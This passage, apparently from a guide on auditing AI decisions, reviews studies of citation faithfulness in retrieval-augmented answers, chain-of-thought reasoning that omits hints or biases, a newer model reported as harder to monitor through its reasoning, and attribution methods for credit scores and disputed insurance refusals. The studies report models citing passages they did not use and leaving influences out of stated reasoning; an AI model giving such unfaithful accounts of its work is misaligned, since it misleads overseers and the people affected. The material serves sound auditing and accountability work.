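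Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and three search agents that other teams had trained from it on four sets of about 500 questions each. Every model received the same five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then took a cited sentence from the answer, copied the four consecutive words with the most characters to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. They counted a case only if the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original cited the altered passage.

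In one case, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

### What the control changes

A model might cite a doctored passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same context without them and subtracted:

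$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The result, the attributable rate, is the share of cases in which the planted words caused the citation. The table gives it for relevant but uncited passages, in per cent:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
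| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The control did not change these numbers. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and because the models always chose the most probable next token, they gave their original answer, which had not cited that passage for that sentence. For passages borrowed from an unrelated question, the control had to be measured, and the models cited such a passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

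The control matters most when the answer already cites the doctored passage for a different sentence. Suppose the insurer takes words from the sentence about the policy exclusion, plants them in P4, and then checks whether the recommendation cites P4. It probably will, because the recommendation already cited P4 for the leak. When Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the answer, the base model cited such passages in 79% to 90% of cases. That rate reflects how they picked the passages and is not evidence of post-rationalisation. They had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the rate without the planted words was 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

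The 2024 headline figure of 57% mostly holds up despite this. It comes from the relevant-but-uncited variant, where the control is zero if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. Wallat and colleagues do not state whether they set the model to do so, so some of the 57% could be ordinary variation between runs. The 55% figure probably holds up too, because they describe looking for citations of the planted statement. It would be worthless if it counted citations anywhere in the answer.

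The 57% and 14% figures are far apart, but the two studies used different models and counted different cases. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the doctored document without dropping the original. Its procedure first produces an answer without citations and then a version with them, which seems likely to encourage post-rationalisation. An organisation cannot assume that either figure applies to its own assistant, since even within the later study the base model's rate was about five times as high on HAGRID as on RAGTruth.

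### Training for correct answers

The three agents in the table learned through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. Their reward came mainly from matching a reference answer (R-Search also earned some for steps in its search). Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that this training made the agents cite more honestly. On every question set, Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by amounts that chance could explain. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four sets, and its 3-point deficit on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

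This makes sense because an agent that finds the right answer receives the full reward even if it cites the wrong passage. But the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven points, half the base rate of 14%, so it could have missed a drop from 14% to 11%. The agents also worked in an unfamiliar format, with five fixed passages instead of their own searches, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The result rules out a large improvement under these conditions, but agents that choose their own sources might behave differently.

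The planting test also detects only one kind of unfaithful citation, the kind that follows matching words. The model may have answered from memory even if the citation doesn't move, and if it does move, the model may still have taken the answer from the original passage and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, but it is safer to say that one citation in seven (one in eleven on QAMPARI) moved when they planted four words. They also concede that citing the doctored passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages and that passage did contain the planted words. They have not checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

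### Answers from memory with citations attached

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether an answer came from the passages the model was given. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had taken the number from the passages if it now gave the false one, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation gave readers almost no help in telling the two apart.

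The rate rises as the false number gets further from the true one. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the year was off by two to five years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. A model is presumably more likely to fall back on memory when the passage looks absurd. These tests can't establish the true rate in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree.

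In early drafts of the method, the researchers also replaced the year in the text of each passage but not in its title, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in the title and appear to remember the date. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates. An insurer would make the same mistake if it edited P1 but not the clause's heading.

Abbas and colleagues also ran the usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support the claim. It did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That argument is right for ordinary passages, but their experiment is odd evidence for it. They had removed the original number from every passage, so the passages cited for claims from memory contradicted those claims, and a careful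 reader would have noticed. The checking model gave those claims slightly higher support scores on average. The test mainly showed that the checker is bad at comparing years, which is a separate reason for buyers of such checkers to be concerned.

Evidence from inside one model also suggests that it cites and answers through partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions twice, once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find the parts of the network that made it start a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the parts they found by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. The study covers one small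 model, and the researchers located these parts using only single-fact questions. When they strengthened the same parts on 6,808 harder questions that draw on several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The method also doesn't prove how the parts connect.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. But this reasoning is also generated text, and it can omit things that changed the answer. If the insurer saved it and an investigator finds "the earlier claim at this address suggests a recurring leak", other data may still have influenced the decision without being mentioned.

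In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the model acknowledges it in its reasoning. Anthropic published the best-known version in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are long superseded. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25% figure as the low point for some kinds of hint.

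Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
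|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The reasoning mentioned least often the two hints that resemble office life. One was an opinion from someone with authority, like the handler's remark about "another slow leak." The other was an answer from an earlier conversation, which is similar to an old memory note.

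The percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For Young's main figures, one AI model judged the responses. A different procedure, using keywords and then a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the main judge, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser standard may all have contributed. The finding that some hints go unmentioned is more reliable than any particular rate.

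Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hints. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a keyword count cannot establish that, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a handler or a household who sees only the recommendation does not see the part most likely to mention the influence, so the insurer should save the reasoning text wherever its vendor supplies it.

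### Unmentioned factors in hiring and lending

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions closer to real ones than exam questions with planted hints: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. One language model read a few files and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of each file that differed only in that factor. Seven models, all from 2025, decided on both versions. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

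Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

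Other factors were less obvious. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved more loans when the applicant seemed proficient in English (4.8 points) or wrote in a formal tone (4.4 points). In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. In the main results, all the gender and race effects that the models' reasoning did not mention favoured women and minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other differences introduced by rewriting the files, and that a factor the reasoning omits can still be legitimate.

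This matters for a lender who has to give specific reasons for refusing a loan. "Your debts are too high for your income" would be specific, true of the applicant and copied faithfully from the model's reasoning, yet the model would have approved an otherwise identical applicant with the same debts. Reasoning that explicitly denies using a factor is no more reliable. The reasoning of Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often included comments on applicants' backgrounds and, in loan cases, described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". In the same task, changing the applicant's gender shifted the model's approvals by 2.1 points, and its reasoning mostly didn't mention gender.

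The method finds tendencies across many files but cannot explain an individual refusal. Each model answered each version only once, so a single changed decision might be chance, and only the imbalance over hundreds of pairs is evidence. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the method detected 85% of the planted preferences, so finding none in the insurer's assistant would not prove that it has none. The method also misses any factor that neither the suggesting model nor the staff proposed testing.

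### Less informative reasoning in a newer model

A model's reasoning does not necessarily become easier to monitor as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning text contains, and that text is less likely to include such information.

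OpenAI notes that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which its staff told the model to evade them, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text. However, the system card also reports the decline in monitorability for the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

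None of these evaluations tested whether Astra's reasoning mentions the document that led it to refuse an insurance claim. A model could omit evidence of sabotage and still report its sources well, or the reverse. But an insurer that used saved reasoning text to answer the household would be relying on a property that the developer says has weakened and could change again with the next model. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

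### What citations and reasoning are still good for

A defender of citations could reasonably reply that readers mainly want to know whether a statement is true, and that a citation tells them where to look. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited a passage containing the right value for 86% to 99% of the claims that came from the passages. Checking citations also catches some of the most harmful answers from memory. Suppose P1 is an unusual policy that covers slow leaks behind fitted units, and the assistant writes the standard exclusion from memory and cites P1. A handler who opens P1 will see the mistake. If P1 does contain the standard exclusion, the statement is correct wherever it came from, and the misleading citation does the household no harm.

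The reply holds for each statement in the recommendation, but not for the decision as a whole. Every cited sentence can be accurate while an uncited passage determines whether the assistant recommends refusal or payment. If the handler checks P1 and P4 and finds both sound, she has still learned nothing about P6, because no sentence in the recommendation mentions the earlier claim.

Stated reasoning has a similar defence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper calling it valuable but "fragile", and that the company says monitoring it has helped reduce misbehaviour in its models. Young's results support the claim that it is valuable, since even the worst model acknowledged about two in five of the hints that influenced it. Stated reasoning is also quick to check. An insurer with 300 doubtful claims can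 search the saved reasoning for the faulty surveyor's name in an afternoon and start with the claims where it mentions his readings.

The insurer should not close the other claims because the model's reasoning does not mention a passage. A passage that is mentioned should be tested early, but it still needs testing, because a model can mention a document that made no difference. Context attribution tests this directly by rerunning the model with parts of the context removed. Until someone has done that for the household's claim, the insurer can truthfully write that the assistant cited the policy clause and the surveyor's report, but not that it based the refusal on them.

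## Finding which fields drove a score

The household's refusal came from a language model, but many systems for credit, insurance pricing and fraud detection compute a score from a fixed list of fields. The inputs are therefore known, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it thousands of times with little computation. Feature attribution measures how much each field mattered by dividing a score, or the gap between two scores, among the fields.

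### Reasons from a three-field score

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points. It deducts 2 points for every 1% of the card limit in use and 40 for every late payment in the past two years, then adds 5 for every year of credit history. It refuses anyone who scores below 520. One applicant uses 70% of her limit, has paid late once and has a three-year history. She scores 600 − 140 − 40 + 15 = 435, so the lender refuses her.

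Card use cost her 140 points, but approved applicants lose points for card use too. The useful comparison is with someone the lender would approve, as Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out for the bank Wells Fargo. In a linear score, where every field adds or subtracts its own points, the contribution of field $k$ is

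$$E_k = b_k\,(x_k^D - x_k^A)$$

Here $b_k$ is the number of points per unit, $x_k^D$ is the declined applicant's value and $x_k^A$ is the value of the approved reference applicant. The contributions add up exactly to the gap between the two scores. The table works them out against two possible references, one with a comfortable pass and one who only just passed:

| Field | Applicant | Comfortable pass | Contribution | Bare pass | Contribution |
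|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit in use | 70% | 20% | −100 | 60% | −20 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Years of history | 3 | 15 | −60 | 8 | −25 |
| Score, and gap | 435 | 635 | −200 | 520 | −85 |

Lenders turn the largest negative contributions into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too much of your credit limit in use". If this lender reports two reasons, the comfortable pass gives heavy card use and a short history. With the same model and applicant data, the bare pass gives the late payment and a short history, and card use drops from first place to last.

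US rules on giving reasons for a refusal leave the choice of reference open, because the official commentary prescribes no single method (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Its examples compare the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the pass mark, or among all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the pass mark, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused rather than approved, and should show the applicant where she fell short. That seems right, but Nair and colleagues describe references at or near the best possible values as common practice.

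Even among people near the pass mark, the choice of reference can change the leading reason for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records so that they knew each applicant's true risk, and trained a model made of many small decision trees. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they replaced a random 50 with the 50 the model treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference mattered more than the model's errors.

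In their most striking case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her card limit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account added 1.87 to her excess risk (in log-odds of default) and her card use subtracted 0.07. Compared with the similar group, the overdue account added 0.61 and her card use added 1.14. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, but they used only 27% of their card limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case for the size of the change, and they don't claim that either group is the correct one.

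### Sharing out a joint effect

A linear score subtracts the same number of points for heavy card use whatever else is in the file. In other models, heavy card use may have little or no effect when the credit history is long but lower the score sharply when it is short. Suppose a two-field model scores the reference applicant at 600. Heavy card use alone would lower the score to 590, a short history alone would lower it to 580, and the two together would lower it to 520. The separate effects add up to only 30 points, so 50 of the 80 points lost appear only when both problems are present.

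The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result on dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players, settles the split by averaging over orders. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ fields, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when the fields in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference's. The value for field $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

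Two fields can change in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Card use lowers the score by 10 points if it changes first and by 60 (from 580 to 520) if it changes after the history, so its Shapley value is −35. The history lowers the score by 20 points if it changes first and by 70 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is −45. The two values add up to the full gap of −80. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and the formula gives the contributions in the earlier table.

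The calculation needs a score for every combination of fields, which means four scores for two fields, eight for three and more than a billion for 30. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a very common tool in credit risk, to estimate the values. Its general version, Kernel SHAP, keeps a random subset of the applicant's fields, fills in the rest from a background sample of other people and runs the model. After many runs, it fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to very small and very large subsets. The equation's coefficients are the estimates. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that this shortcut assumes the fields are independent. A faster version, Tree SHAP, works only on models built from decision trees. In both versions, the background sample serves as the reference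 applicant, so a lender can change the reasons by changing the sample.

Splitting a joint effect equally can also keep the most useful reason out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and heavy card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only together, while overdue accounts add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for the short history and card use, 3 for the overdue accounts and 2.5 for the applications, so a letter with two reasons names the last two. If the lender had the card-use figure wrong, correcting it could remove the whole 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

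Ranking fields by what each would change on its own isn't a safe replacement. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both fields zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. A lender can at least run both calculations, which takes little computation, and have a person look at the refusals where the two give different fields.

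### The smallest change that would reverse the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of answer. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the applicant's data that would have altered the result. Finding one is a search for the nearest passing record $x'$:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 520$$

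The function $f$ is the score, and $d$ measures the distance between the real record $x$ and the altered one. The applicant with 435 points needs another 85 to pass. She would have passed with 17 more years of history, or by using 27.5% of her limit instead of 70%, even though card use ranked last among the reasons in the comparison with a bare pass. The late payment ranked first, but without it she would have had only 475 points, and the lender would still have refused her.

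Which change is "smallest" depends on $d$, and the data don't determine how many years of history equal ten percentage points of card use. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats this as a central difficulty, since the fields have scales that don't map onto one another. Someone at the lender has to decide how to compare them, preferably by considering what people can do, since nobody can add 17 years of history by next month.

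An applicant who treats the explanation as advice faces two further problems. She may follow only part of it. In tests on tree-based models, *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) found that making only the three most important recommended changes still reversed the result in 70.3% to 100% of cases. The lender may also retrain the model before she reapplies. In a small demonstration, *ReasonX* (2026) trained two decision trees in the same way on separate halves of one income dataset and found that some changes that worked under one tree did not fully work under the other. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tries to prevent this by looking for changes that would work under a set of plausible retrained models. An explanation of a past refusal remains true after retraining, but a lender shouldn't present it as a promise of future approval.

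### Methods that give different reasons

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Twenty-one had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had come across a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

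Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models for four datasets. One model predicted a risk rating for criminal defendants from seven fields. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the fields were negatively correlated for several defendants, so fields near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 fields. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

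More recent work on credit risk supports this. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Across the whole dataset, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important fields but agreed only weakly on their order, with a rank correlation of 0.43. With so few fields, chance could explain a correlation of that size. LIME's top field ranked eleventh under SHAP.

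These findings don't show that the methods are broken. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), many of the methods compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree, and a disagreement is informative only when both methods use the same baseline and fill in missing fields the same way. This doesn't help the applicant much, because the lender's letter gives her a list of reasons without the quantity they are based on, and a lender with several defensible methods can pick the one whose reasons are least awkward. To limit this choice, the lender should settle on the method, the baseline and the number of reasons before it refuses anyone, and save them with the model version.

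Retraining a model can change how its fields rank, even when the method stays the same. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost identically, and SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest fields consistently, but the order of the fields in the middle varied. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that equally good models often produce conflicting attributions. By contrast, *CredWise* (2026) found a correlation of 0.996 between a credit model's field rankings for 2017 and for 2018.

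All of these rankings are averages over many people. A field in the middle of the overall list can be the main reason for one person's refusal, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that the reasons in refusal letters are stable. A lender can test this by retraining its model 20 times with different seeds, explaining the same 500 refusals each time and counting how often the first reason changes. It can also compare explanation software by running different tools on the same models. FinRegLab, a research organisation, did this with tools from seven companies to see whether they gave consistent information about underwriting models.

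### Overlapping fields and proxies

Overlap between fields is one likely cause of the instability. Suppose a lender's file records the same late payment in two fields, and the payment is worth 60 points. The model can put all 60 points on one field or 30 on each, and every applicant gets the same score either way. If it splits the points, each field ranks below a 40-point contribution from card use, and the late payment may be left out of a short letter. Chance in training can determine which version the lender gets.

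Sudjianto and Burakov found a large overlap between fields in their simulation. They left out one group of fields at a time and measured how much information about default was lost. For refused applicants, these losses added up to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the whole record carried between 1.39 and 1.58. The remaining fields made up for much of the missing information. Interactions between fields also affect these sums, so the shortfall isn't a pure measure of overlap.

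The usual remedy is to group fields that describe the same thing. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card limit, balance and percentage in use as one block, because changing only one of them creates an impossible record, such as a €4,000 balance on a €5,000 limit with 10% in use. A model's score for such a record explains nothing about a real customer. With grouping, however, the lender learns that the card block drove the refusal but not whether to write "high balance" or "low limit" as the reason.

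Overlap is more serious when a lender or insurer deliberately withholds a field, because other fields can act as proxies and carry the withheld information into the score. Suppose the insurer's fraud score leaves out ethnicity but deducts 30 points for claims from ten postcodes where 60% of residents belong to one minority, compared with 10% elsewhere. Feature attribution correctly gives ethnicity a contribution of zero and postcode a contribution of −30. A letter that names the postcode would be accurate about the model but wouldn't reveal the link between postcode and ethnicity.

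The insurer can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the withheld attribute from the remaining fields. If its predictions are much better than guesses based on each group's share of the population, the fields contain information about the attribute. That doesn't prove the score uses this information, so the insurer should also compare scores between the groups and check whether the gap shrinks when it removes the postcode. The insurer needs to know the attribute for at least a sample of people, and data protection law may restrict that. Even if the result is clear, the insurer still has to judge whether using the postcode is justified, since the postcodes where one group is concentrated might also have more fraud.

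US lenders now have less legal pressure to run such tests. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation on equal credit. That test covered policies that are neutral on paper but harm a protected group. Lenders are still banned from treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Congress wanted lenders to give reasons partly to discourage that kind of discrimination, and a letter that names a harmless field instead of the real reason defeats that purpose.

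### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to read. In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate curves or tables, one for each field:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_K(x_K)$$

A field's contribution is the difference between two points on its curve. Since the fields have no joint effects, their order doesn't matter and each contribution can be calculated exactly. Some versions add a few two-field terms, which people can still plot and inspect. But the reasons for the three-field score changed with the reference, even though that model was as readable as a model can be. A readable model can also contain duplicates and proxies, although they are easier to spot.

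The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets, and Krishna and colleagues make a similar remark in passing. But *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) cites research showing that a task often has many models of nearly equal accuracy, which can differ in simplicity. None of these statements gives a figure a lender could use, so the lender has to measure the difference in accuracy itself, by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and testing them on later ones. If, at the same approval rate, the complex model catches 620 of 1,000 later defaults and the readable one catches 610, the lender can weigh the cost of ten more defaults against the drawback of giving reasons it can't fully defend.

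A lender that keeps the complex model can still constrain it. Nair and colleagues demonstrated their method on a neural network that they had forced to be monotone, so that a change for the worse in a field could never improve the score. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, without that constraint, one refused applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length lowered her score relative to the random comparison group. The model wasn't at fault, because the researchers had simulated data in which a short credit history lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. A monotone model would have been slightly wrong about those data, but it would never have produced "your credit history is too long" as a reason for refusal.

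## Testing which passages changed an answer

The most direct way to learn whether a passage influenced the refusal is to remove it from the prompt and rerun the model. The insurer can do this for the household's claim because it saved the whole prompt, including passages P1 to P8. The recommendation cites P1 (the policy clause) and P4 (the surveyor's report), but not P6 or P7, which the insurer has traced to a single withdrawn memo about an earlier claim.

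### The removal test step by step

1. Restore the stored context. Load the prompt exactly as the model received it, with the standing instructions, the handler's message and the tool results. Don't repeat the search, because the index has changed since then and may return other passages.
2. Fix the model version and the settings. Use the same release and the same temperature, but let the random seed vary, or every repeat may come out the same.
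3. Define the outcome before running anything. The insurer counts "recommends refusal" against everything else, so a refusal in different words is still a refusal. If a recommendation is unclear, someone who doesn't know which passages were missing decides how to count it.
4. Repeat the unchanged run. This gives the normal refusal rate and also checks the restoration. If only five runs in 20 refuse, either the original refusal was a rare draw or something is missing from the restored context.
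5. Remove one passage at a time, with the same number of runs for each. Leave the other passages in their old order with their old labels, and don't fill the gap with a new passage.
6. Remove groups of passages that may carry the same information.

Step 2 becomes impossible once the vendor has retired the model. The insurer can test a newer release, but the same note may affect it differently. If the newer release also refuses in about the same share of unchanged runs, its results are some evidence about the old model, but the insurer should tell the household which model it tested. It is safer to run the test as soon as someone disputes a decision. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also keep a copy for as long as it keeps its records.

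### Twenty runs of each version

The insurer ran each version of the context 20 times:

| Context | Refusals in 20 runs | p-value against the unchanged context |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | |
| Without P1 (cited) | 18 | 1 |
| Without P4 (cited) | 12 | 0.06 |
| Without P6 | 18 | 1 |
| Without P7 | 18 | 1 |
| Without P2, P3, P5 or P8 (one at a time) | 17 to 19 | 1 |
| Without P6 and P7 | 4 | 0.00002 |

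P1 had no detectable effect, although the recommendation cites it. With only 20 runs on each side, the true difference could still be as large as about 20 percentage points. But if the insurer told the household that the assistant refused because of P1, it would have no evidence for that claim.

The result for P4 is unsettled. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed. The two conditions together produced 30 refusals in 40 runs. If P4 made no difference, those 30 would fall at random between the conditions, and about 6% of random splits are at least as uneven as 18 to 12. The lower count would have had to be 11 to pass the usual threshold of 5%. If the true rates are 90% and 60%, the insurer needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should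 do 40 new runs of each, because adding runs one by one until the p-value fell below 0.05 could produce a "finding" by luck.

Testing nine removals also makes it more likely that at least one will seem to change the answer by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by nine, to about 0.006. The joint removal of P6 and P7 still passes easily, while the removal of P4 is further from passing than before.

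### Two copies of one memo

Removing only P6 or only P7 left the model with the same content in the other copy, so an investigator who stopped after the single removals would have concluded that neither passage affected the recommendation. When the insurer removed both, the model recommended refusal in only 4 of 20 runs. The withdrawn memo, which the recommendation never mentions, had more effect on the result than anything else the insurer tested.

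The Shapley value, an input's average effect over all orders of adding the inputs, divides this effect between the copies. With the other passages kept, the refusal rate is 0.2 with neither copy and 0.9 with one or both. Whichever copy comes first adds 0.7 and the second adds nothing, so each copy's value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.9) = 0.35$$

Removing P6 alone changed nothing, so this does not mean that removing it would lower the refusal rate by 35 points. In a letter to the household, it is clearer to treat the memo as one source and report what happened when it was removed.

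Duplicates are common in RAG. A search engine picks passages for their relevance, so it tends to return several copies of the relevant fact, as *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out. The paper describes a system called EVICT, which hides the part of a document image that a model cites, asks the question again and withholds the answer if it hasn't changed. Duplicated evidence can make this check withhold correct answers. On questions about charts, most of the answers that didn't change were correct.

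*CUE-R* (2026) reports a pattern like the insurer's in RAG experiments, where removing both supporting passages did far more damage than removing either one. Adding a duplicate often left the answer the same but affected the model's behaviour in other ways. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) suggests that repetition may reinforce a correct answer by making its words more probable. Presumably it could reinforce a wrong one too. In the insurer's case, a second copy could add little because one copy already produced 18 refusals.

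Choosing which groups to remove is the hard part. Testing all 28 pairs of eight passages would take 560 runs, and testing larger groups would take many more. The insurer tested one pair because its lineage records showed that both passages came from the same memo. Without such records, it could group passages that state the same fact. If another passage quotes the same exclusion as P1, the two should also be removed together.

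### What the test costs

The table covers ten conditions: the unchanged context, eight single removals and one paired removal. At 20 runs each, that is 200 calls to the model. If each prompt has 9,000 tokens and each call takes ten seconds, the test uses 1.8 million input tokens and takes about half an hour when the calls run one at a time.

Calculating exact Shapley values for all eight passages would require testing all 256 possible subsets. At 20 calls per subset, the insurer would need 5,120 calls, 46 million tokens and about 14 hours.

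Testing the handler's remark, the standing instructions and any memory notes adds 20 calls for each item. For one disputed claim, the testing costs little compared with an hour of a lawyer's time. Making 200 calls for each of the 100,000 claims a year would take 20 million calls, so an insurer would normally test disputed claims and a sample of the rest.

### ContextCite

Repeated runs are practical for testing eight passages but not for finding which of 500 sentences led to a statement. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer model calls because it removes many sentences at once and doesn't generate new answers.

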